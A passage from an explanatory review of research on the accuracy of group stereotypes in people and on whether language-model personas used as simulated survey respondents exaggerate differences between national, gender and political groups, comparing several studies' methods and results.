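The gap between those two correlations is surprisingly small. If people's errors were independent, the average of only four such judges would reach a correlation of about 0.79, and most samples are much larger. Noise in the criterion may explain some of the shortfall, but the most likely explanation for the rest is that people share many of their mistakes. A model that learns from millions of writers would pick up those shared mistakes too.

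People were less accurate about the size of gender differences. They underestimated differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic results, such as average grades in different college majors, and overestimated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. When Eagly and Hall scored only the size of the differences and ignored their direction, accuracy fell slightly. A single slope for "gender stereotypes" would therefore average the overestimates and underestimates together.

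The pattern may partly reflect how researchers measure the real differences between groups. They can often take occupations and grades from records, but they usually measure personality and attitudes by asking people to describe themselves. If self-descriptions understate the real differences, accurate beliefs about personality will look exaggerated.

### National character

The main counterexample to Jussim's conclusion is *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005). In this study, 3,989 people, mostly college students, described the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as one from anxious and worrying to calm and relaxed. Most of the cultures were countries, but some were parts of countries, such as Northern Ireland or German-speaking Switzerland.

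Each scale corresponded to one of the 30 traits in a standard personality questionnaire, which groups them under the Big Five factors of neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. For the criterion, the researchers used the questionnaire's results from two earlier projects, one in which 11,479 people in 47 cultures each described somebody they knew well and another in which 25,732 people in 30 cultures described themselves.

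Any two raters barely agreed about their own compatriots, with a median correlation of 0.17. But averaging the answers of about 81 raters per culture produced very stable profiles. Men and women described the typical member of their culture in nearly the same way, as did students at different universities in the same country, so these were real, shared beliefs.

People's beliefs about their own culture's typical personality had almost nothing to do with the measured personalities. Terracciano and colleagues first compared each culture's believed profile with its measured profile across all 30 traits, using a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for none. The median was 0.00 when acquaintances rated personality and −0.02 when people rated their own. England had the worst match on acquaintances' ratings, at −0.57. Poland was the only culture with a significant positive match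 on both measures, but its coefficients were only 0.40 and 0.46. The researchers then took one trait at a time and checked whether cultures whose members believed they were higher on it really were higher. The median across the 70 correlations was 0.04.

The believed differences were also much larger than the measured ones. On a scale where 10 points equal one standard deviation, the German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points more conscientious than Indonesians rated theirs. The largest measured difference in conscientiousness between any two cultures was 8 points. The comparison is rough, because the two instruments differ and no rater compared Switzerland with Indonesia directly. However, in an earlier study, people who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines compared the typical American with the typical Filipino. They largely agreed with one another,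 but their judgments didn't match the measured differences either.

By the measures used for models, this is the third pattern, large differences unrelated to the real ones. It is not caricature, because the differences in a caricature go in the right direction. A lack of contact can't explain it, since the raters were describing the people they lived among. Terracciano and colleagues conclude that beliefs about national character are social constructions and may help to maintain a national identity.

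One reason for the low correlations may be that personality differs little between countries. Small differences are hard to detect, so even well-informed people might rank the countries wrongly. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, compared 130,602 people from 22 countries and concluded that the countries were more alike than different, though their survey was online and in English, which probably made the respondents more alike than their populations. But if people recognised that the differences were small, their descriptions of their compatriots would not vary so much between countries.

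If these beliefs don't come from personality, they may come partly from language. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (2018) links stereotypes of Canadians and Americans to the words people in each country use on Twitter. Because language models learn from text, a model might acquire the stereotype of the agreeable Canadian from how Canadians write, even if nobody had stated it.

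### How alike the members of a group seem

All these results concern averages, but a person can know a group's average and still be wrong about how much its members differ. In *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* (1991), Judd, Ryan and Park tested how accurately people judge these differences within their own group (the in-group) and within another (the out-group).

Researchers examined people's estimates of both dispersion, meaning how much a group's members vary, and stereotypicality, meaning how closely they fit the group's stereotype. People overestimated how many out-group members fit the stereotype, which supports the view that stereotypes of outsiders are overgeneralisations. Whether people overestimated or underestimated dispersion depended on the measure used.

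The out-group homogeneity effect is the tendency to see outsiders as more alike than members of one's own group. The effect is relative, so people who overestimate the variety in both groups can still show it if they overestimate their own group's variety more. Judd and colleagues linked the effect to knowledge of the groups. People had different ideas about which attributes vary most in the in-group and in the out-group, and this difference was related to how much they underestimated the out-group's variety relative to their own group's.

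This is an important limitation of Jussim's reviews, because few of the correlations in them would reveal whether people overestimate how alike a group's members are.

### Whether self-reports are a fair criterion

Terracciano and colleagues' result depends on the personality questionnaire being accurate. Jussim and colleagues point out that Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) compared national stereotypes of conscientiousness with behaviour and found the stereotypes highly accurate. If behaviour is the better criterion, the error was in the questionnaires rather than the stereotypes.

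The usual explanation is the reference-group effect. People asked whether they are punctual probably compare themselves with the people around them. If the Swiss compare themselves with other Swiss people and Indonesians with other Indonesians, both averages will be near the middle of the scale, however large the real difference is. Country averages would then differ little and correlate only weakly with other measures.

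Terracciano and colleagues have some evidence for their view. For most of the 30 traits, cultures that scored higher on self-reports also scored higher on acquaintances' ratings, and neighbours such as Germany and Austria had similar profiles. If people had compared themselves only with their compatriots, the averages would not have shown these patterns. But the agreement between the two kinds of rating is weaker evidence than it seems, because people and their acquaintances usually live in the same country and may judge by the same standard.

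Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, describe further problems with comparing questionnaire answers across cultures. People in some cultures are more inclined to agree with any statement, choose extreme answers or present themselves favourably. Questionnaires can limit the effect of the tendency to agree by including as many statements that count against a trait as for it. A single question can also mislead. Few Filipinos reported enjoying roller coasters because roller coasters are rare in the Philippines, so their answers didn't show that they dislike excitement.

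The roller coaster example also counts against behavioural criteria, because behaviour depends on people's circumstances as well as their personalities. Terracciano and colleagues suggest that people may infer national character from a country's economic conditions, history and customs. If so, the belief that the Swiss are conscientious could accurately describe how Switzerland runs but not the personalities of Swiss people. Nobody has established what people mean by such beliefs, so it is unclear which criterion is fair.

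Self-reports can still be useful, since beliefs about gender and age match them well in many countries, as do Americans' beliefs about which party holds which attitudes. One possible reason is that women and men in the same country, or Democrats and Republicans, judge themselves by more similar standards than the Swiss and Indonesians do. This would make comparisons between nations the hardest case. But women may still compare themselves mainly with other women, which would shrink the measured gender differences and make beliefs about them look exaggerated.

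Studies of ethnic groups outside North America fit this account, but there are too few to prove it. Danes were highly accurate when they estimated how likely members of 70 immigrant groups were to receive public assistance, which doesn't depend on how people see themselves. Beliefs about the values of different ethnic groups in Finland had little accuracy. The same doubt applies when researchers score models against self-reports such as the World Values Survey, because an American and a Yemeni who both rate their trust in science 7 out of 10 may not mean the same thing by it.

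### Who takes part and which beliefs researchers test

Many of the judges in this research are students, whose beliefs may be better informed than other people's. Terracciano and colleagues could partly check this because they also had adult samples in Italy and Ethiopia. The profiles from adults and students matched closely in Italy (0.90) and fairly well in Ethiopia (0.62). For most other stereotypes, there is little evidence about judges in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and South America.

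Student samples cause a different problem when researchers use them as the criterion. If people describe women in general and researchers compare their answers with data from a class of female psychology students, an accurate belief may look wrong. In Jussim's reviews, 94% of consensual correlations for gender stereotypes exceed 0.50 when the criterion sample matches the group well, compared with 80% when it doesn't. Poorly matched samples therefore probably make stereotypes look less accurate than they are.

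The choice of attributes can raise the correlation between people's estimates and the truth without making their errors any smaller. Suppose people's estimates equal the true differences plus random errors, and correlate 0.50 with the truth. If a researcher chooses attributes whose true differences vary twice as much, and the errors stay the same size, the correlation rises to 0.76. For example, when people estimate women's share of each occupation, a high correlation is much easier to reach if the list includes both nursing and plumbing than if women's share is near half in every occupation listed.

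Researchers can also test only the beliefs that they can compare with an objective measure. Such measures exist for college graduation rates but not for laziness or greed, so some of the most hostile stereotypes are the least likely to enter the reviews. Jussim's average therefore doesn't show how accurate the untested beliefs are. However, the reviews draw on studies from many laboratories and cover many groups, and Jussim has revised his conclusions about nationality and politics where the evidence went against them.

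The choice of which studies to cite can also favour critics of stereotype accuracy. An article in the science magazine Nautilus criticised Naomi Ellemers, a social psychologist at Utrecht University, for omitting 16 studies showing accurate gender stereotypes from a review that cited over 100 articles.

Bian and Cimpian object that numerical estimates miss the generic beliefs people really hold. Jussim replies that they offer no evidence on how many stereotypes are generic. He also argues that if people had no statistical knowledge of groups, their estimates would be unrelated to the real figures, but the two are related. His second point is a good answer to the claim that people don't know the statistics, but it doesn't show whether they use that knowledge when they write about groups without being asked for numbers. Most of what a model learns about groups comes from that kind of writing.

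### Critics who dispute what accuracy implies

Some critics object less to the correlations than to how people might use them. *Content and application inaccuracy in social stereotyping*, Charles Stangor's chapter in the 1995 book *Stereotype Accuracy*, separates two errors. A belief can be wrong about the group, or it can be right about the group and still lead to a wrong judgment of one member. The reviews measure only the first.

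In 1998 Susan Fiske objected to the conclusions of Jussim, McCauley and Lee. Fiske described them as letting an employer with two otherwise equal résumés prefer the applicant whose group had done better in the job before. Fiske argued that this did not follow from their premises and noted that it conflicted with American civil rights law. Jussim and colleagues answer that the three had not discussed the law and had argued only that an accurate belief about a group can improve a judgment about a person. Fiske's point holds despite that answer, because an employer can predict correctly and still discriminate.

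Hall accepts the accuracy of beliefs about groups but distrusts their use. In a 2017 article, Hall and Jin Goh wrote that a stereotype fits an individual well only if the group has no variation or the person is exactly average. Jussim and colleagues consider this standard too strict, since an estimate can be useful without being exactly right.

Another objection is that even if a stereotype is accurate now, its accuracy does not show why it is true or how long it will stay true. In the mid-20th century, large American law firms refused to hire Jewish lawyers, who found work in areas those firms considered undignified, such as mergers and acquisitions. That work later became very profitable. Somebody who knew only that some of the country's richest lawyers were Jewish would have an accurate belief but might attribute the lawyers' wealth to the character of Jews, when the cause was discrimination.

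Newer research supports the idea that gender stereotypes depend on social conditions. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* (2026) describes a study of opinion polls from 22 countries in 1995 and 40 in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents. In every country, most people considered men more ambitious and courageous and women more affectionate and socially skilled. But the belief that women are the more caring sex was more common where women were more concentrated in care and service jobs, and the belief that the sexes are equally competent was more common where women earned more university degrees. Eagly, one of the researchers, concludes in the abstract of a talk, *The Psychology of Gender Reconsidered*, that equality has to begin with the social position of women and men rather than with erasing stereotypes.

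Stereotypes may also help create the differences they describe, for example if pupils learn less because their teachers expect less of them. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), a summary of Jussim's book, argues that such self-fulfilling prophecies are real but usually weak and short-lived, and that expectations match reality mainly because they reflect it. Most of that evidence concerns how one person's expectations affect another. A published reply to the summary argues that stereotypes shape society through collective action, which small effects on individual pupils would not rule out.

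## The case that personas are caricatures

Americans tend to be right about the direction of differences between Democrats and Republicans but wrong about their size, an error predicted by one theory of how people think about groups. Those who consider personas caricatures argue that language models make the same error, often to a greater degree.

### How distinctive traits distort beliefs

People often imagine the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% of them are. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) explains such beliefs with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. Representative traits come to mind first, so people give them too much weight.

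The measure of representativeness is a likelihood ratio:

*R* = Pr(trait | group) / Pr(trait | comparison group)

Here Pr(trait | group) is the share of the group that has the trait. If 10% of the Irish and 2% of people elsewhere have red hair, the ratio *R* for red hair is 10/2, or 5. For all other hair colours together it is 90/98, or about 0.92. In one version of the theory, people multiply each trait's true share by *R* to the power θ, where θ is the strength of the heuristic, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With θ = 1, red hair gets 10 × 5 = 50 and the other colours get 90 × 0.92 = 83, so people would believe that about 38% of the Irish have red hair. With θ = 0, they would believe the true figure of 10%.

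A group's stereotype depends as much on the comparison group as on the group itself. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but are more likely to be stereotyped as Catholic when compared with the Scots. Florida is known for its elderly residents because it differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65. Yet only about 17% of Floridians are that old, and the largest age group is 19 to 44, much as it is elsewhere.

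Bordalo and colleagues tested the effect of the comparison group by showing 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In a typical version, 13 girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys in the same mix of colours. Others saw boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls. The girls' shirts were the same in both versions, but 46% of participants thought the girls' rarer colour was the more common one when it was distinctive, compared with 35% when it was not. Across several experiments of this kind, the results went in the predicted direction in eight of 11 samples.

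### From distinctive traits to exaggerated averages

The same mechanism can distort beliefs about survey answers. If high answers are more typical of one group and low answers of the other, people will give too much weight to the first group's high answers and the second group's low ones. To a first approximation, the believed average is then

believed mean of group = (1 + γ) × true mean of group − γ × true mean of other group

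where γ (gamma) measures the strength of the distortion.

For example, one question in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, is about who should pay for health care. An answer of 1 means a government insurance plan and 7 means private insurance. The average answers are 4.9 for Republicans and 3.1 for Democrats, according to Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. If γ is 0.5, the believed averages are

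Republicans: 1.5 × 4.9 − 0.5 × 3.1 = 5.8

Democrats: 1.5 × 3.1 − 0.5 × 4.9 = 2.2

The true gap is 1.8 points and the believed gap is 3.6. In general, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the true one. If γ were the same for every question, the believed differences would correlate perfectly with the true ones, with a slope of 1 + 2γ. This is the same pattern as the caricaturing model's in the earlier invented example.

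Americans' beliefs about politics fit this prediction well. Bordalo and colleagues used the ANES and a survey of moral views among 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between the two sides, by an average of 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales.

The theory also predicts that errors will be largest when a group's most distinctive answers are not its most common ones. In the moral survey, conservatives averaged 4.21 out of 6 when asked how relevant caring for the weak is to right and wrong, but people guessed 3.15. The most distinctively conservative answers to this question were low, and few conservatives gave them. On whether killing a human being can ever be right, conservatives' most distinctive answer was also their most common, and people guessed an average of 2.90, close to the actual 2.99.

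Beliefs about race and gender fit the theory less well, since they are often roughly accurate, as Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge.

The theory describes human memory, but a language model could plausibly acquire the same distortion from the text it learns from. Writers tend to mention what sets a group apart rather than what it shares with everyone else. Americans probably mention their party mostly when they are talking about politics, and those who talk about politics most may hold the strongest views. A model trained on such text could link the word "Republican" with the most distinctively Republican opinions. Nobody has shown that models acquire the distortion this way, but researchers have tested whether they have it.

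### What models believe about Democrats and Republicans

Jeoung and colleagues fitted the equation to the answers of six language models. They used ten ANES questions on topics such as abortion, defence spending and women's rights, each answered by about 7,000 to 40,000 Democrats and Republicans. They also used a questionnaire about moral values that 716 Democrats and Republicans had completed. The models placed "Democrats" and "Republicans" on each scale, and the researchers repeated the procedure 20 times. The ANES asks respondents to place the two parties as well as themselves, so the researchers could also compare the models with people on those questions.

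| Average γ | Political questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| People's guesses | 0.44 | – |

All six models exaggerated the political differences more than people did. The averages understate how much some models differ from people, because γ becomes unstable when the true gap is small. On women's rights, the parties differed by only 0.27 points, so even a modest overestimate by people produced a γ of 3.26. The median γ over the ten questions is 0.12 for people, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4 and 1.35 for GPT-3.5.

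On health insurance, the true gap between Republicans and Democrats was 1.8 points, and people's guesses implied a gap of 2.25. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans at 6.9 and Democrats at 2.3, a gap of 4.6. Across the nine questions with seven-point scales, the true gap averaged 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 in people's guesses, 2.2 in Llama 2's answers and 3.7 in GPT-3.5's.

The equation fits only roughly. Jeoung and colleagues calculated γ from the Republican averages. For health insurance, GPT-3.5's γ was 1.11, which would put its answer for Democrats at 1.1, but it answered 2.3. GPT-4 had the opposite imbalance, placing Democrats about 1.5 points too far toward their own end of the scale and Republicans only about 0.5. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its answers more varied, left these errors almost unchanged, so they were not random noise.

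The human data may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The ANES averages pool respondents from several decades. If the two parties' supporters have moved apart in that time, a model that correctly describes today's gap will seem to exaggerate. People's guesses don't have this problem, because they come from the same years as the answers they are compared with. A party's official position may also be more extreme than the average view of its supporters, so a respondent or a model could describe the party correctly but not its voters. This difference cannot explain the exaggeration in the moral survey that Bordalo and colleagues used, where people described a "typical" liberal or conservative.

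These are also second-order answers, and the same models might have exaggerated less in character, as the ones that Zhao and colleagues tested did.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three ways of correcting the models through the prompt. They warned the model about the representativeness heuristic, asked it for reasons, or showed it its first answer with an explanation of the heuristic and asked for a revision. They scored the results with κ (kappa), which is the likelihood ratio of the answer most distinctive of Republicans in a model's output, divided by the share of real Republicans who gave that answer.

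On the political questions, all three prompts reduced κ by at least 40% in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for real respondents. Asking for reasons generally worked best on the political questions, and asking for a revision worked best on the moral ones. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 started below the human figure on the political questions, and the prompts had little consistent effect on them.

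However, κ can fall without the gap between the parties shrinking. A model that always answers 6 for Republicans and 5 for Democrats gets the same κ as one that always answers 6 and 1. The prompts may just have made the models' answers more varied.

### CoMPosT and the language of personas

Models also write free text as personas, and free text has no scale for measuring a gap. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) introduced one of the first methods for detecting caricature in such text, named after the four things that define a simulation (context, model, persona and topic). They had GPT-4 write online forum posts and interview answers as 15 personas, including "a person" with no further description, and generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

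In their definition, a caricature has to meet two criteria. The first is individuation, meaning that the persona's texts are recognisably different from those of an unspecified person. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, using 80% of the texts, and tested it on the rest. The classifier did better than chance for every persona, and in the interviews it was right more than 95% of the time.

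The second test is exaggeration. The researchers had GPT-4 write as the persona with no topic, and on the topic with no particular persona. They found the words that distinguish these two sets of texts and used them to build a scale from "about the topic" to "about the persona". If *s* is a text's average position on that scale, then

exaggeration = [*s*(persona and topic) − *s*(topic only)] / [*s*(persona only) − *s*(topic only)]

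A score of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as an unspecified person would. A score of 1 means that the topic hardly affects the text, which is mostly about being that kind of person. For instance, when the topic was computers and electronics, a simulated unspecified person wrote about them, but a simulated nonbinary person wrote about identity.

In the forum posts, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions. This seems reasonable, since a vague topic gives the model little to write about except the persona. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend specific topics.

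The method's main limitation is that both of its reference points are texts by the same model. The calculation includes no forum posts by real nonbinary people, so the score cannot show whether they write about their identity less than the persona does. It measures how much the persona displaces the topic, not whether it exaggerates a real group difference. The method can also miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, even though one of its texts was an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner.

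Lutz and colleagues later found that self-descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied than those of other racial and ethnic groups and contained more "marked" words, which statistically set a group's texts apart. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) places caricatured personas in simulated social networks and links the way researchers construct the personas to how polarised the network becomes. In these networks, a persona's exaggerations could affect more than its own answers because other personas respond to them.

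### How much a group label explains

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026) makes the broadest comparison with real people. It covers 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey. The human data come from 14,704 Americans and 91,774 people in 63 countries.

The researchers tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, they gave each model the profiles of about 100 real respondents, which listed attributes such as age, sex, education and, for Americans, race and political views. Depending on the prompt format, the model had to either simulate the person and give a single answer or give a probability for every possible answer.

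To measure stereotyping, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers a group label explains. Statisticians call this share η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between groups / total variation

If every conservative gave one answer and every liberal another, political views would explain all the variation and η² would be 1. If the groups had identical averages, it would be 0. The stereotyping index is the share for the model minus the share for real people:

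Δη² = η²(model) − η²(people)

A positive index means that the label determines answers more in the simulation than in reality.

The clearest example is a question about confidence in banks. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers. Across seven categories from very liberal to very conservative, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24%. In the simulated answers, political views explain up to about 67% of the variation. When the question is whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the variation among real people and 60–69% in the models.

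The index was positive for every model in both surveys. A second measure, which ignores the numerical order of the answers, gave the same overall result, so the error is not just a product of how the researchers turned answers into numbers.

They then considered what would happen if a company or a campaign used the simulation to choose a target audience. For each question, they compared the group most likely to give a high answer with the group least likely to. In Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. Across all the models, the median ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the real gap. On one World Values Survey question, about whether governments or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than 5 percentage points among real respondents and 74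 points in the simulation.

These results only partly support the caricature reading, because η², like Chae and colleagues' measure, does not measure the direction of a difference. In Sonnet's answers, the wrong group had the highest score in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of the inflated gaps are therefore closer to the third reading, in which the simulated differences are largely unrelated to the real ones.

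The small number of simulated respondents is another problem. If *N* people fall into *k* groups at random, the group label will still explain some of the variation by chance, on average a share of

(*k* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

With seven political categories and 100 respondents, that is about 6%. For the human data, which include thousands of people, it is close to zero. The problem is potentially much worse for countries, because about 90 respondents per question are spread over dozens of countries, leaving very few in each. Small samples also inflate the gap between the highest and lowest groups. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling the same respondents, which does not remove the inflation.

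The median index for the American survey was between about 3 and 10 percentage points, so chance could explain much of it, but chance cannot explain the difference between 1.5% and 67%. The extreme cases are therefore better evidence of caricature than the typical ones.

### Comparing models with a lookup table

If a persona carried useful knowledge of its group, its answers should be at least as accurate as a simple prediction from the same facts. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tests this with a lookup table built from half of the real respondents. For each question, the table gives the most common answer among people who share a set of attributes, such as country, education and age group, or among a broader group if fewer than 20 people share them. The researchers then measured how often the table and the models correctly predicted the answers of respondents in the other half.

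The results for the single-answer format, along with the median stereotyping index in percentage points, were as follows.

| | Correct, American survey | Index, American survey | Correct, World Values Survey | Index, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 2.6 | 17.9% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 5.1 | 24.9% | 13.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 4.8 | 17.0% | 8.7 |
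| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 8.1 | 23.6% | 10.7 |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | – | 38.8% | – |

No language model beat the table in either format. The best ones tied with it on American attitudes, but every one was at least 11 points behind it on the World Values Survey. A standard statistical model that used the same attributes scored 62.2% on the American questions, higher than both the table and the language models.

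Scoring a simulation by exact matches is a little unfair, because it counts some variety that a researcher would want as error. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes. A table that always predicts yes will be right 60% of the time. A perfect simulation, in which 60% of the personas say yes and 40% say no, will match the real respondents only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), because it reproduces the disagreement within the group.

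The probability format avoids this problem because a model can express the disagreement directly. The researchers scored the probability each model gave to the respondent's real answer, and the table still did better in every case, though often by a small margin. Giving partial credit for answers close to the right one did not change the result.

Sonnet and Llama 70B predicted the overall spread of answers in a population well. When they gave probabilities for the American questions, their combined distribution scored below 0.02 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match to the real one and 1 is the worst possible. Checking only these totals could miss a caricature, because if a model makes conservatives too conservative and liberals too liberal, the two errors can cancel out.

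The table has a large advantage because it is built from real people's answers to the same question. The comparison suggests that personas add nothing to existing survey data when the aim is to predict an individual's answer from demographics. It does not show that personas are useless for new questions, such as a company's questions about a new product, for which no such table exists.

### What larger and newer models changed

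In the single-answer results, the larger model in each family had a higher stereotyping index than the smaller one in both surveys, so these errors may not disappear as models improve. The comparison is imperfect because some of the American medians cover eight combinations of question and group and others cover 12, but the increase for Llama on the World Values Survey, from 3.0 to 13.6 points, is large.

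Both larger models did, however, predict individual answers to the World Values Survey better than the smaller ones, by about 7 percentage points, and they followed instructions more reliably. When asked for probabilities on that survey, Llama 8B gave an unusable answer 85% of the time, and Llama 70B never did. A larger model can therefore be more accurate about individuals and still rely more heavily on their group.

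The Claude models' predictions were still somewhat unstable. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of their predictions on the American survey, while repeating an identical prompt changed only 1 to 3%. An index based on a single wording is therefore less certain than it appears when reported to several decimal places.

More recent models exaggerate too, at least about American politics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and two smaller models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.8 27B. Each model received the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of every respondent in the test sample. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was too large, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people.

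This study is stronger evidence than the July index because it simulates as many people as the human sample contains. The researchers also compared two separate samples of real people, and the share that party explained differed between them by a factor of at most 1.2, so chance is a poor explanation for the models' results.

The personas in each party were also too alike. On one survey, Gemma's standard deviation within parties was about 60% of the human figure, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was less than half. Since the gap between the parties was too large, the simulation is a caricature in both senses.

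GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every measure, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one go. Seeing its earlier answers could have made its later ones more consistent with them, so its extremity may not be a result of its size or ability.

The simulated respondents' opinions on different issues were more closely linked than real people's. A real person who holds the typical Republican view on one issue may well hold a Democratic view on another. The researchers adjusted the answers to each question so that the totals matched the real survey, but on one survey the links between issues were still 1.54 and 2.43 times as strong as among real people.

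Most of the evidence for caricature comes from political groups in the United States, whose differences people also exaggerate. Some studies of other groups and prompts find that personas differ less than the real groups do.

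## The case that personas carry accurate group tendencies

Personas can stand in for survey respondents only if the model's answers lean in the same direction as each group's answers, and by about as much. The idea that a model could do this goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which studied OpenAI's GPT-3. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 has many biases, both for and against particular groups, and that the description of a person determines which of them appear in its answers. Researchers had previously mostly treated bias as a single property of a model.

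Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as the extent to which a model's output links ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in the same way as human subgroups do. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and they should be able to infer the persona's background from it. The text should follow naturally from that background, and it should reproduce the relationships between beliefs, demographics and behaviour in human data. The last criterion comes closest to testing whether group differences are accurate, though the paper sets no numerical threshold for it.

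### Silicon sampling

The researchers wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in a real survey. Their study of voting used the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and its backstories covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts. GPT-3 then continued a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each candidate's name.

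Some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others, so GPT-3's overall opinions match no real population. Silicon sampling gets around this by taking the mix of people from the survey:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

For each backstory, the method multiplies the model's estimate of how that kind of person votes by the survey's estimate of how common such people are, then adds up the results. The method works only if the model accurately predicts how each kind of person votes.

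GPT-3's vote totals differed from the participants' reported totals by about 1 to 6 percentage points. Its individual votes agreed closely with theirs, with tetrachoric correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three elections. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two underlying leanings agree from yes-or-no answers. More than half of the correlations within subgroups were 0.90 or higher. The only clear failure was among independents who lean toward neither party.

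This is less impressive than it sounds, because the backstories included party and ideology, and it takes little knowledge of a group to predict that a Republican will vote for the Republican. When Argyle and colleagues removed parts of the backstories, party was the best predictor of the vote, although demographics alone still helped. They also counted any probability above 50% as a vote, which hides whether the model was too certain.

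Their other two studies are better evidence against caricature. In one, the researchers gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to 11 survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. For each pair of questions, they calculated Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The values for people and for GPT-3 differed by 0.026 on average, and questions that were weakly related among people were weakly related in the simulation too. Exaggerated group differences would have made the associations too strong. But Cramér's V doesn't measure direction, so it can't show whether the differences were in the right direction.

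In the other study, people and GPT-3 personas described Democrats and Republicans in four words each, and 2,873 evaluators judged the lists. The evaluators thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, when chance would give 33%. The lower rate for GPT-3 suggests its personas weren't caricatures, since a caricature's party should be easier to guess than a real person's.

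Comparisons between countries also provide some evidence. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in the European Social Survey, adding a country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The label clearly carried some information, although a model that exaggerated the differences between countries could produce the same correlation. Groups within a country may be harder to simulate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested Korean personas and found that the simulated answers were off by 29 percentage points on average. On the one question that divided the public, the personas put demographic groups in the right order in 10 of 22 comparisons, about as often as guessing would.

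### Americans and South Koreans

*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak, 2025) is the study that bears most directly on stereotypes. In August 2023, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea. The models filled in a ten-item questionnaire, with two items for each of the Big Five traits, in English or Korean. They completed it 1,000 times for each of the eight combinations of model, nationality and language. The main analysis used GPT-4 because GPT-3.5's answers to items about the same trait were inconsistent.

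The human scores used for comparison came from two earlier studies, one of Americans answering in English and one of Koreans answering in Korean. The Koreans scored lower on all five traits (the questionnaire measures emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism). GPT-4's simulated Koreans also scored lower than its simulated Americans on all five when each persona answered in its own language. The table shows how many points higher the Americans scored, on scales from 2 to 14.

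| Trait | Real people | GPT-4, each persona in its own language | GPT-4, both in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

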